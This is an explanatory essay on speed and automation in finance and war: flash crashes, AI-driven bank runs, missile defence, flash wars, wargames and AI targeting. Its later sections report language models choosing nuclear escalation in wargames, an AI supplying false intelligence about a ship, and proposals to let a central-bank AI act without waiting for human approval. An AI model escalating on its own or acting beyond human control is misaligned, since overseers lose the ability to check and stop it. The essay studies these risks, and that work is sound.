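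The official account of one such day is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, produced it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report at length and adds its own analysis of every E-mini trade that day and the three days before.

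By the early afternoon the market was unusually volatile, and standing offers to buy were dwindling. At 2:32 pm in New York, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so its selling would increase as other traders exchanged more contracts. If they exchanged 100,000 in one minute, its target for the next would be about 9,000.

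Fast traders and other firms bought the first contracts, then began to resell them. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price fell by about 3 percent, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Some buyers also sold shares or funds such as SPY to offset their purchases, so the fall spread from Chicago to the stock exchanges.

The fast traders then passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of all volume, but ended up holding only about 200 more. This raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, and the fund's program sold faster as volume rose. By 2:45:28 less than 1 percent of the morning's standing offers to buy were left.

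At that moment an automatic rule at the Chicago exchange stopped trades in the E-mini for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or withdraw orders. Trading then reopened with an auction, prices steadied, and the E-mini began to recover. Individual shares went on falling for a while, partly because many small investors had left orders to sell automatically if the price dropped. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds were made at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 prices. Some shares in large companies sold for a penny. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to where it had started, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

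The fast traders helped to deepen Thursday's crash using the same methods that had been harmless on Wednesday. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 of these accounts among more than 15,000 and found that their buying and selling followed prices in the same way during the crash as on the days before. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, while the price fell further.

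Researchers still dispute how much the fund's sale mattered. One study found that half of its orders waited passively for a buyer instead of following the price down, and American prosecutors later won a conviction against Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large fake orders to sell that day. On the official account, though, stopping the fund's sale hardly required a faster machine, because it ran for 13 minutes before the pause, long enough for someone at the fund to intervene. The official report's executive summary highlights the danger of large automated sales that take no account of price, which a price limit in the program would have removed.

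### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's own software ruined the firm, which was then one of the largest traders of American shares. On 1 August 2012 Knight started using new software to take part in a trading scheme that the New York Stock Exchange launched that morning. A technician had installed the new code on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, customers' orders triggered an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function kept buying and selling because it no longer registered that the orders were complete.

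The SEC found that Knight had sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It traded 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million. Outside investors rescued the firm within days, and a rival acquired it the next year.

Knight's systems flagged the problem before trading opened, in 97 emails to staff that mentioned an error and named the old function, but nobody treated the emails as an alarm. Once the losses began, staff had to find the cause while the servers kept trading. Before they understood the problem, they made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to misbehave like the eighth.

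A faster expert might have saved Knight some of the money, but a rule that stopped its servers once the firm's holdings passed a set limit would have done so too. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking adequate controls of this kind and for not having a second technician check the installation. The exchange had received approval for its scheme only about four weeks earlier, so competition for the new business may have hurried the work. That would fit the last step of the race claim, in which rivals cut testing, but the SEC did not find that haste caused the mistake.

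### What a pause can and cannot do

The five-second pause in Chicago was a circuit breaker. It stopped each sale from triggering the next and gave buyers time to place new orders, though it was too short for anyone to work out why prices were falling. Prices began to recover immediately afterwards, which suggests that the pause helped, but there is no way to test what would have happened without it.

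Longer pauses give people time to think. The circuit breaker for the whole American share market did not trip that day because its lowest threshold was a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow fell just over 9 percent. Regulators have since tightened the rules. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, stops again at 13 percent, and ends for the day at 20 percent. The two shorter halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. Separate limits pause trading in individual shares.

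The 7 percent rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Each time, the market reopened without a flash crash. A pause can interrupt a fall that trading programs cause by reacting to one another, but it cannot raise the value of companies, and prices kept falling for much of the month because the bad news was real.

A trading halt can also make things worse. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market after 7 percent. It closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour, and the authorities suspended it. Many observers blamed investors who had rushed to sell before the halt could trap them. The two thresholds were close together, so investors who had just seen the first halt had a strong reason to sell before the second. On 24 August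 2015, almost 1,300 separate halts on American exchanges made it hard for traders to value funds while the shares those funds held were not trading.

### Auctions in place of a race

A circuit breaker interrupts trading after something has gone wrong. Budish, Cramton and Shim propose removing the reason for the speed race by holding frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at once at a single price. Orders that arrive within the same interval would count as simultaneous.

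If news raises the value of the share from £10.01 to £10.10, the market maker usually has time to withdraw its old offer before the next auction. A lead of 10 microseconds helps a sniper only if the news breaks in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which are 0.01% of the tenth of a second between auctions. Even then, snipers who want the same shares have to outbid one another, so the price rises towards £10.10 and the market maker loses little. Firms would compete on price and have far less reason to buy another cable.

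In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim add that batching should make small flash crashes less likely, because market makers will leave larger offers when they fear sniping less. They also argue that continuous trading is designed as if computers were infinitely fast, whereas an auction gives each computer time to process the last price before the next trade.

This evidence is mostly theoretical. The 17 percent saving in London is an estimate of what would happen without races, not a result from an exchange that abolished them. Some European exchanges run short auctions alongside their continuous markets, but traders still race in the continuous markets. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Batching would also have done little to help Knight, whose servers would have sent their unwanted orders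 to every auction.

### A model of a run with AI investors

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2025) that AI could shorten financial crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Such crises are a larger danger than an afternoon's fall in share prices. In a run, banks and funds sell what they own and withdraw what they have lent because they expect others to do the same. The first to leave get the best prices, and the last may go bankrupt.

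In their model each investor must either run or stay. The model uses five quantities:

- θ (theta) is the strength of the financial system, measured as the share of investors whose exit would cause a crisis. At 0.35, a crisis follows if 35 percent get out.
- b is what an investor receives for staying if no crisis happens.
- c is the cost of staying, such as interest on borrowed money, which the investor pays in either case.
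- μ (mu) is the share of investors that are AI systems. The rest are human.
- p is the probability that a human who tries to run gets out. An AI system always does.

Investors neither earn nor pay anything for running, and a human who tries to run but fails to get out receives the same as one who stayed. Nobody knows the system's strength, θ, exactly, and each investor has only a rough private estimate. A run brings the system down if θ is below the critical threshold, θ*.

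To find it, take an investor whose estimate leaves him exactly undecided. He can't tell whether he is more worried or less worried than the others, so he treats every share of investors trying to run, from none to all, as equally likely. If all of them tried, the share that got out would be (1 − μ)p + μ, which is the successful humans plus all the AI systems. Call this E. If only half tried, half of E would get out. The system therefore survives as long as the share trying to run is below θ/E, and the undecided investor puts the probability of that at θ/E. He is undecided because staying, like running, is worth nothing to him on average:

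b(θ/E) − c = 0

Solving for θ gives the threshold:

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ]

Suppose staying costs half of what it can earn (c/b = 0.5) and a human who runs gets out 60 percent of the time.

| Share of AI investors | Share that could get out if all ran | Crisis threshold θ* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Half | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A system with a strength of 0.35 is safe when every investor is human but suffers a run when half are AI. The banks are the same in both cases, but in the second each investor knows that more of the others could withdraw, and so has more reason to withdraw first.

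The formula does not include time, however. It represents speed only as a better chance of getting out, so it works the same way for any technology that improves that chance. If a phone app let every human get out, p would be 1 and the threshold would be 0.50 even with no AI investors. Something similar happened in March 2023, when customers of Silicon Valley Bank used ordinary online banking to withdraw more than $40 billion in a day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. The model therefore supports the claim that easier exit makes runs more likely, but the forecast of crises within minutes rests on separate reasoning about how AI systems would behave.

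Part of that reasoning is that if AI gives investors more accurate private estimates, the threshold stays where it is, but fewer investors flee from a sound system and nearly all flee from a weak one. If investors' AI systems also rely on the same public data, a run can start merely because everyone expects it. Danielsson and Uthemann think this is likely because banks buy data from a few suppliers and may copy whichever AI designs succeed. They expect calmer markets on most days but worse crises, and the calm could persuade regulators that the danger had fallen. They have not measured how similar banks' AI systems are.

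### An AI for the central bank

A run could be over before a central bank that decides by committee has finished discussing it. To address this, Danielsson and Uthemann's policy brief, *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges arising from artificial intelligence* (2025), recommends that central banks and regulators have their own AI systems, with the staff responsible for financial stability in charge of them rather than the IT department. Since a leading system can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, they expect most authorities to hire a supplier, preferably one in their own country.

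They would then connect this AI directly to the AI systems of banks and other authorities. A central bank might ask each bank's system what it would sell if government bonds fell by 5 percent. It could add up the answers, tell every system what the combined sales would do to prices, and ask again, repeating this until the answers stopped changing much. It could then test whether an offer of loans would stop the selling. The Bank of England ran a similar exercise with people at the financial firms in 2023 and 2024, but it had only two rounds.

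The most important proposal for a fast crisis is support that starts automatically. In one version, the central bank would lend cash or securities to banks as soon as a market measure crossed a published threshold. In the other, the central bank's AI would test possible responses through its links with the banks' systems and then carry out the best one, either by itself or with a person watching. Danielsson and Uthemann think both will probably be necessary. They argue that waiting for a person to approve the response might cause a run, because banks' systems could anticipate the delay and withdraw early.

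Automatic support could also prevent a run without being used. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, argues that a known commitment by the central bank to step in once prices have fallen by a certain amount will keep AI systems from coordinating on strategies that profit only if prices fall further. The commitment has to be credible before the crisis begins.

### How well the remedy follows from the model

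The model shows how AI investors could make runs more likely. It contains no central bank, so it doesn't show that an AI there would reduce that risk, and the case for using one depends on reasoning outside the model.

Suppose every investor is an AI system, so the threshold is 0.50. The central bank then promises that, if a crisis happens, it will pay a fifth of b to each investor who stayed. This makes staying less dangerous, and the same calculation now gives a threshold of 0.375. A financial system with a strength of 0.45 would suffer a run without the promise but not with it.

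But banks may respond to the promise by borrowing more, which economists call moral hazard. If that lowers the strength of the system from 0.45 to 0.35, the run happens after all, and the central bank has to pay. Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge this problem and suggest requiring banks to pledge assets worth more than the loans. Danielsson also warns that traders could game a badly designed trigger. If the central bank promised to buy bonds whenever their price fell by 5 percent, a fund that expected a fall of 4 percent might sell heavily to push the fall to 5 percent and trigger the purchases.

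Lending is safer to automate than buying shares because a loan is easier to reverse after a false alarm. During the flash crash, prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. A bank that had received an automatic loan against good assets could have repaid it the next day, but a central bank that had bought shares at a fixed price could not simply have undone the purchase. Lending is only safer if the borrower is solvent, which a price trigger can't establish.

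Ordinary software could issue a loan that starts at a published threshold, without an AI choosing anything, because the rule is set in advance, like the pause in Chicago. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that circuit breakers, which are also simple rules, will contain AI, since a clever system could anticipate a halt and sell in another market first. Yet they want AI systems to anticipate automatic support. The two views are compatible because a system that expects a halt has a reason to sell early, while one that expects support has a reason to wait. The content of a rule can therefore matter more than the intelligence of the system enforcing it.

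The case for letting the central bank's AI choose the response is weaker, and the strongest evidence against it comes from Danielsson and Uthemann themselves. They argue that AI learns from past data but every crisis is different, so AI will be least reliable when its decisions matter most. A central bank's AI would have the same weakness. The links they propose between systems might supply some of the missing data by showing how banks' systems would react to a crisis that has never happened. But a system may behave differently in a real panic than in a test, and a bank that wants cheap loans has a reason to make its system's test responses look alarming.

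They also write that the authorities are losing an arms race with private firms. Banks do race one another, and in an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, the pair argue that little or nothing can slow banks' adoption of AI. Unlike a rival bank or navy, though, a central bank and its fellow regulators can set rules for the other side. Regulators can require banks to hold more cash, or funds to ask investors for notice before a withdrawal. In the model, holding more cash raises θ, and requiring notice lowers the share that can get out in time. If AI raised the threshold from 0.30 to 0.50, regulators could restore safety by raising the system's strength above 0.50, though banks would then lend less in normal times.

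### What the authorities have done so far

Danielsson and Uthemann found in 2025 that most authorities preferred a slow and cautious approach to AI, though several had recognised the danger to financial stability. The International Monetary Fund had advised regulators and exchanges in October 2024 to consider whether AI-driven trading called for new or revised circuit breakers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, warned the next month about many firms trading in similar ways and depending on a few AI suppliers. In October 2025, it found that most authorities were still at an early stage even in monitoring how firms use AI.

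The Bank of England went into more detail in April 2025, warning that trading systems might learn that periods of stress are profitable for them and act to make these more likely. Its plans focused on monitoring and working with other regulators, and did not include an AI that would intervene in markets. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank, the Treasury and the financial regulator for waiting to see what happened, and called for stress tests based on an AI-driven market shock.

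By then the Bank had moved part of the way towards faster support. In January 2025 it opened applications for a scheme that would lend to pension funds, insurers and certain other funds if the market for British government bonds stopped working properly. Firms sign up and the Bank checks them before any crisis, which removes much of the delay in acting. Its officials still decide when to open the scheme, so they still need time to understand what is happening and authorise the lending.

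## Autonomous weapons and the risk of unintended escalation

Missile defence is the strongest case for the necessity claim because a warship's crew may have less than half a minute to stop a missile. A central bank, by comparison, may take an hour to approve a loan and still be in time to stop a bank run.

### The seconds a ship has

A missile that flies just above the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until it is close. A ship's radar can first see it at a distance, in kilometres, of roughly

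4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. A radar 20 metres above the water can therefore see a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 km away. A missile just below the speed of sound, at 300 metres a second, covers that distance in 93 seconds. One that flies at 900 metres a second needs only 31.

The crew can't use all of that time, because their interceptor missile has to fly out and should meet the attacker well away from the ship. Suppose the interceptor also flies at 900 metres a second and must hit the attacker at least 5 km from the ship, and the crew needs three seconds to see whether it missed.

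| Seconds after the missile first appears | Slower missile | Faster missile |
|---|---|---|
| It hits the ship | 93 | 31 |
| Last moment to launch a single interceptor | 71 | 20 |
| Last moment to launch the first, if the crew wants time for a second try | 60 | 3 |

In three seconds, a crew can press a button but can hardly judge whether a mark on a screen is a missile. The crew could instead fire two interceptors at once, which moves the deadline back to 20 seconds but uses an extra interceptor. A radar aircraft would help more. At 3,000 metres, it could detect the same missile from about 235 km away, which would give the fleet more than four minutes. How much a ship needs automatic fire therefore depends partly on the fleet's other equipment.

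Close-in guns are the last defence and leave crews the least time to react. The American Phalanx has its own radar and shoots at anything that meets set criteria. On 30 January 2024, according to CNN, a missile fired by Houthi forces in Yemen came within about a mile of the destroyer *Gravely* before a Phalanx shot it down. Travelling at just under the speed of sound, the missile was about five seconds from the ship. The crew decides beforehand when to switch the gun on and can switch it off, so officially a person is on the loop, but nobody has time to intervene in the last five seconds. Leaving the gun off is also dangerous. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby.

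Aegis, which directs a warship's longer-range missiles, lets the crew choose its setting. In some settings an officer approves each launch, and in the most automatic one the ship fires at anything that fits the rules unless someone stops it. According to an article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, the risk of escalation is relatively low when people can still intervene in such defences, but the systems could misidentify a civilian aircraft. The Patriot system, which protects troops and bases on land, also lets its crew choose between approving launches and vetoing them.

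Missile defence therefore establishes the broad necessity claim for some attacks. It does little to support the narrow claim, because Phalanx, which entered service in 1980, follows rules that people wrote in advance.

### Patriot's mistakes in 2003

American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, near the Kuwaiti border, one battery's computer classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The aircraft's identification signal was not working, and the battery had no link to the wider network, which might have identified the plane as friendly. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. Britain's Ministry of Defence later found that the criteria for classifying anti-radar missiles were too broad, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the plane if the crew had waited.

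Ten days later, a Patriot unit's computer displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that headquarters ordered the battery to bring its launchers to ready so that they could fire if necessary. But the battery was in automatic mode, and the computer fired the launchers once they were ready. They destroyed an American Navy jet and killed its pilot. Unlike the people who approved a bad recommendation in the Tornado's case, those involved here did not realise they were giving permission to fire.

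The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot crews had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks. The 2003 Iraq war involved no such attacks. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles and probably destroyed them all, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The batteries also mistakenly hit two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. Because there were so few enemy missiles and so many friendly flights, even that low rate meant that nearly one in five of the targets they hit was friendly.

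More human control would not necessarily have prevented the shooting down of the Tornado. In July 1988, officers aboard the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* themselves decided to fire on an approaching aircraft that turned out to be an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. In all these cases, the failures began before the last minute. A network link could have given the crew that shot down the Tornado a second source of information, and a rule reserving automatic mode for mass attacks would have suited a war that involved only nine missiles.

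### What American policy requires

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Federation of American Scientists quoted this definition when the Pentagon first issued its policy on these weapons in 2012. The current version of the policy is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09.

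The directive does not require a human in the loop, though people often think it does. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can do this by choosing where and when to switch a weapon on. It also does not ban any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). Its main safeguard is that senior officials review a weapon before development and again before it enters service. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attack, including those described above, are exempt, so the strictest review applies to weapons that search for targets.

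National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how he would limit the risks if a revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or left operators less room for judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes him as saying that the current procedures ensure weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area, can be stopped by a person and resist enemy manipulation. Yearly reviews need not weaken these safeguards,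 since a fixed text will eventually fail to fit new weapons. Shorter testing would matter more, because it is the last step in the race claim.

### How a flash war might start

A flash war is a hypothetical escalation in which opposing automated forces react to each other faster than commanders can stop them. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer describe this danger in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). A flash war could begin, for example, between two rival fleets of armed drone boats that patrol the same strait during a crisis, each with permission to defend itself.

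1. One boat's sensors mistake sunlight on the water for the flame of a rocket, and it opens fire.
2. The rival boats detect a real attack and shoot back.
3. The first fleet now detects several attackers, and all its boats join in.
4. Both commanders learn that a battle is under way, but not who started it.
5. Each government assumes the worst and sends larger forces.

The software's only mistake involves the sunlight. After that, every boat does what its owner intended. Neither navy could have found the problem by testing its own boats, because the danger lies in how the two fleets interact, and rivals don't test their secret software together.

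*Preventing a flash war*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, compares unintended escalation by autonomous weapons to the way trading programs deepened the 2010 flash crash. The essay, by two current or former soldiers and a mathematician, notes that the main difference is that an exchange can halt trading for everyone, while nobody has that power over two armies. It also describes a risk for forces that still require human approval. If software reports that tanks have crossed a border and offers three responses, a commander with minutes to choose may accept the software's judgement.

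The last step in the sequence is the weakest. Governments can decide that an attack was an accident, as the United States did when it accepted Iraq's explanation for the attack on the *Stark* and did not retaliate. But the two countries were not in a confrontation at the time. Two governments that already expected war would find it harder to believe an apology, especially if they had only fragments of data from the boats.

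### When weapons are slower than decisions

Automated forces can outrun their commanders only if decisions set the pace of the fighting. If each side waits to be hit before it responds, one round of fire takes

decision time + travel time of the weapon

Suppose a senior commander needs ten minutes to learn of a clash and stop it. The table shows how many complete rounds the two sides could fire in that time.

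| Weapon | Travel time | Officers take two minutes to decide | Software takes one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming signal or laser | Almost none | 5 | 600 |
| Small drones 200 metres apart, at 20 metres a second | 10 seconds | 4 | 54 |
| Anti-ship missile from 100 km, at 300 metres a second | 5.5 minutes | 1 | 1 |

Automation greatly changes exchanges of jamming signals but has little effect on missile exchanges, so the flash-war argument is strongest for electronic warfare, cyber operations and drones at close range.

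Long missile flight times protect commanders less if neither side waits for impact before firing back. A satellite or radar may detect a missile launch, and software could fire back at once. The other side's software could respond to that launch, and both fleets might empty their launchers before the first missile landed. Missiles usually cannot be recalled, so commanders who noticed the exchange after one minute could not stop the missiles already in flight.

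A rule that let ships shoot down missiles automatically but required an officer's approval before they fired at the attacker would restore the delay. A navy would give up little by following this rule if it expected most of its ships to survive the first strike, but it would be tempted to drop the rule if it expected to lose them all. As Jervis argues, forces that can survive a surprise attack can wait before responding.

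### RAND's game of 2020

No flash war has happened, so much of the evidence comes from war games, in which people act out a crisis. The best known appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They imagined a future in which the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance China, the dominant power in East Asia, and all sides have AI and autonomous weapons. According to Wong in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the question was whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

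The Sasakawa article recounts the moves, beginning with China's declaration that it would impose its will on the region. The Americans answered with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI adviser, but this had little effect because the carrier was so old-fashioned. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully automatic, and China only watched.

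The escalation began when China, on its AI's advice, sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players couldn't see the point of this, and the blockade failed. China moved on to submarine attacks, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down unmanned aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a Chinese submarine with people aboard. "It was a different game after that," Wong recalls. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew with casualties. When play stopped, the Americans were considering an attack on China's carriers.

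RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the wargame, but misunderstanding between the players seems to explain it at least as well. China's players apparently saw attacks on empty ships and aircraft as low-risk, and the Americans could not tell what the AI's blockade was for. Neither problem depends on software that acts in milliseconds. Human players also chose the decisive steps, including sinking the submarine.

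The game suggests that the risk of escalation depends on which jobs go to machines. RAND considered escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, because losing a drone creates less pressure for revenge than losing a crew. Japan and the United States came closer to this arrangement. In China's case, an AI guided the choices, and Chinese sailors died as a result. But the allies' caution left them reacting for most of the game while China decided when to escalate.

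RAND also found that crewed ships may deter better than unmanned ones, presumably because they put lives at risk. Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, but such a signal works only if the rival can see it. These findings all come from one exploratory game, and other players might have ignored the destroyer or protested to China about the cargo ship.

### Later games with people and with language models

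Players in wargames don't always hand control to AI when they can. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* gives a participant's account of a game at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, in which congressional staff and China specialists played Chinese military leaders. They could let an AI system that had been 95 percent accurate in tests defend the fleet. Every group insisted on approving each shot, even as the crisis grew worse. In the participant's game, the system then malfunctioned and killed American troops anyway. The malfunction was scripted, so it isn't evidence of how often real systems fail, but the players themselves chose to require human approval.

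CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* ran crisis games with experienced players in 2023 and randomly varied what the players knew about each side's AI capabilities. The balance of those capabilities seemed unlikely to change the players' perception of escalation risk. This is evidence against the idea that AI alone makes leaders nervous. The games didn't test a clash between automatic weapons, in which leaders would perceive the risk too late to affect the outcome.

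*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed in particular actions, and their simulated debates were implausibly harmonious. Describing the players as pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which suggests that the models were poor substitutes for a varied group of people.

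*Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute, describes another Taiwan game, in which an AI model and a group of people played America's National Security Council in separate games. The people sent ships through a Chinese blockade and called an attack on a satellite an act of war, and China backed down. The model behaved more cautiously, and China invaded. Each played only once, so chance or the Chinese team's mood could explain the difference. Still, a count of a model's aggressive moves is an incomplete measure of danger, because the other side reacts to weakness as well as to threats.

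In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), leading models played nuclear-armed rivals and used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. League and Dawson tried to produce similar escalation at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a centre of American nuclear weapons research, in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). Their models found ways out of a border crisis without using nuclear weapons, even after one side received extra ones. The models used them only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

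That suggests the goal rather than the model was the cause, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also let models write their own moves, while Payne's had them choose from a list, and they don't know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs that would vary one thing at a time. Even those runs would not settle how a model behaves in a new crisis. In their games about Napoleon, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game, as if the model were repeating the historical record.

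A game with human players can reveal a misunderstanding that its designers hadn't thought of, as happened with the destroyer, but not how probable that misunderstanding is in a real crisis. Games between models have another limit. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that war games are valuable as data about people, which games between models don't provide. League and Dawson answer that a model's habits are worth studying if leaders are going to take its advice. Neither kind of game resembles two fleets of drones firing at each other according to programmed rules. To study that, engineers would have to let the actual control programs of opposing weapons interact in a simulation, but a navy has only the programs for its own weapons.

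### Targeting in the war with Iran

The American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Operation Epic Fury, provides evidence from a real war, though mainly about how AI helps people choose targets. American forces used Anthropic's Claude with Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the two systems generated and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the pace was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

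The time available to check each target depends on how many people share the work. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but people working in parallel can spend longer on each. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in a 2024 study that an American army corps using Maven could match, with about 20 people, a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. If 20 people each worked a twelve-hour shift and divided 1,000 targets among them, they would have about 14 minutes per target. At 5,000 targets a day, a rate Kane and Chaudhry cite for a later stage of the program, they would have less than three.

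Fourteen minutes may be enough to compare coordinates with a recent photograph, but probably not to find out whether a former barracks has become a school, unless someone has already done that research. Armies can study fixed targets for months before a war, so the number of new targets matters more than the total.

The dispute over checking AI targeting grew after an American strike killed at least 175 people, most of them children, at a school in Minab. It is unclear whether Claude or Maven had any part in choosing the target. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Kane and Chaudhry share this concern because a model that gives exact coordinates in fluent prose makes people more likely to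 defer to it. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* credits Maven with making targeting decisions ten times faster "without sacrificing analytical judgement", although its author, Ved Shinde, is otherwise wary of military AI. Neither Shinde nor the critics provide error rates to support their claims.

Selecting targets faster can increase the number of mistakes even if people check each one as well as before. At an error rate of 1 percent, 100 targets a day would include one mistake and 1,000 would include ten. Real error rates may be higher. Some reports put the error rate of Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected Hamas members in Gaza, at around 10 percent.

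All this is decision support, in which software recommends and a person decides. In autonomous fire, the weapon selects and attacks the target itself. Writers often confuse the two, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* makes this complaint about the debate over autonomous weapons in general. A flash war requires autonomous fire on both sides, because any step that waits for a person slows the exchange. Epic Fury therefore shows that AI can speed up a bombing campaign, but it gives no evidence that commanders can lose control of a battle.

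AI decision support can cause escalation even when people make the decisions at their own pace. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) discusses a CNN report that AI had given the American military false intelligence about a Chinese ship during the war with Iran. Requiring a person to approve an attack is a weak safeguard if the evidence is wrong and there is no independent way to check it. *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, so that the rules would cover the software that shapes the decision as well as the missile. This would close a real gap, but it could also leave reviewers with too much ordinary software to assess.

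### Whether the slower side loses

Hegseth argued bluntly for speed in a speech at SpaceX in early 2026, quoted in the Lowy article, telling his audience to question every requirement, delete the dumb ones and "accelerate like hell". The Sasakawa article also makes a case for speed, though without enthusiasm. It predicts that the side that has many autonomous systems and decides faster will have an overwhelming advantage, and says it is doubtful that anyone can stop countries from using them. RAND's game gives some support to the claim that speed is an advantage, since the allies' slower decisions left them reacting to China.

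Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on Directive 3000.09 at the Pentagon, started from the fear of losing quickly in *When Speed Kills* (2019). A country that expects its rival's machines to win in the opening hours has a reason to strike first, or to automate before its own systems are ready. But Horowitz also argued that the generals who would have to buy autonomous weapons are often cautious about them, because commanders want weapons that do what they are told, and even a fast weapon is a poor one if it may start an unwanted battle.

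He also considered whether automation could keep the peace. If President Kennedy had blockaded Cuba in 1962 with ships programmed to fire on any Soviet vessel that crossed the line, Soviet leaders could not have hoped that an American captain would lose his nerve, and they might have turned their ships back sooner. For the threat to work, the Americans would have had to convince Moscow that the ships really were automatic, and a Soviet leader might have taken that for a bluff. A faulty sensor could also have started the war that the blockade was meant to prevent, and this danger would have been greater the more faithfully the software carried out the threat.

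Altmann and Sauer are more pessimistic. They expect autonomous weapons to spread quickly, because much of the technology is commercial software that others can copy, and they think swarms at close range would leave each side only seconds to react. Their argument is persuasive for the kinds of fighting in the first two rows of the table above. The restraint Horowitz describes is also weaker there, since a commander may accept a risk of accidents if the alternative is losing every drone in the first minute.

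Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay (2022) question whether war will become so fast. *Prediction and Judgment* divides a decision into prediction (filling in missing information) and judgement (deciding what matters and how much). AI makes prediction easier. A program may estimate a 90 percent chance that a vehicle carries rockets, but someone still has to decide whether a 10 percent chance of killing a family is acceptable. More predictions create more occasions for judgement, which makes good judgement more valuable. Enemies will also corrupt the data and behave in new ways. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect confusion and organisational friction more than quick robotic wars.

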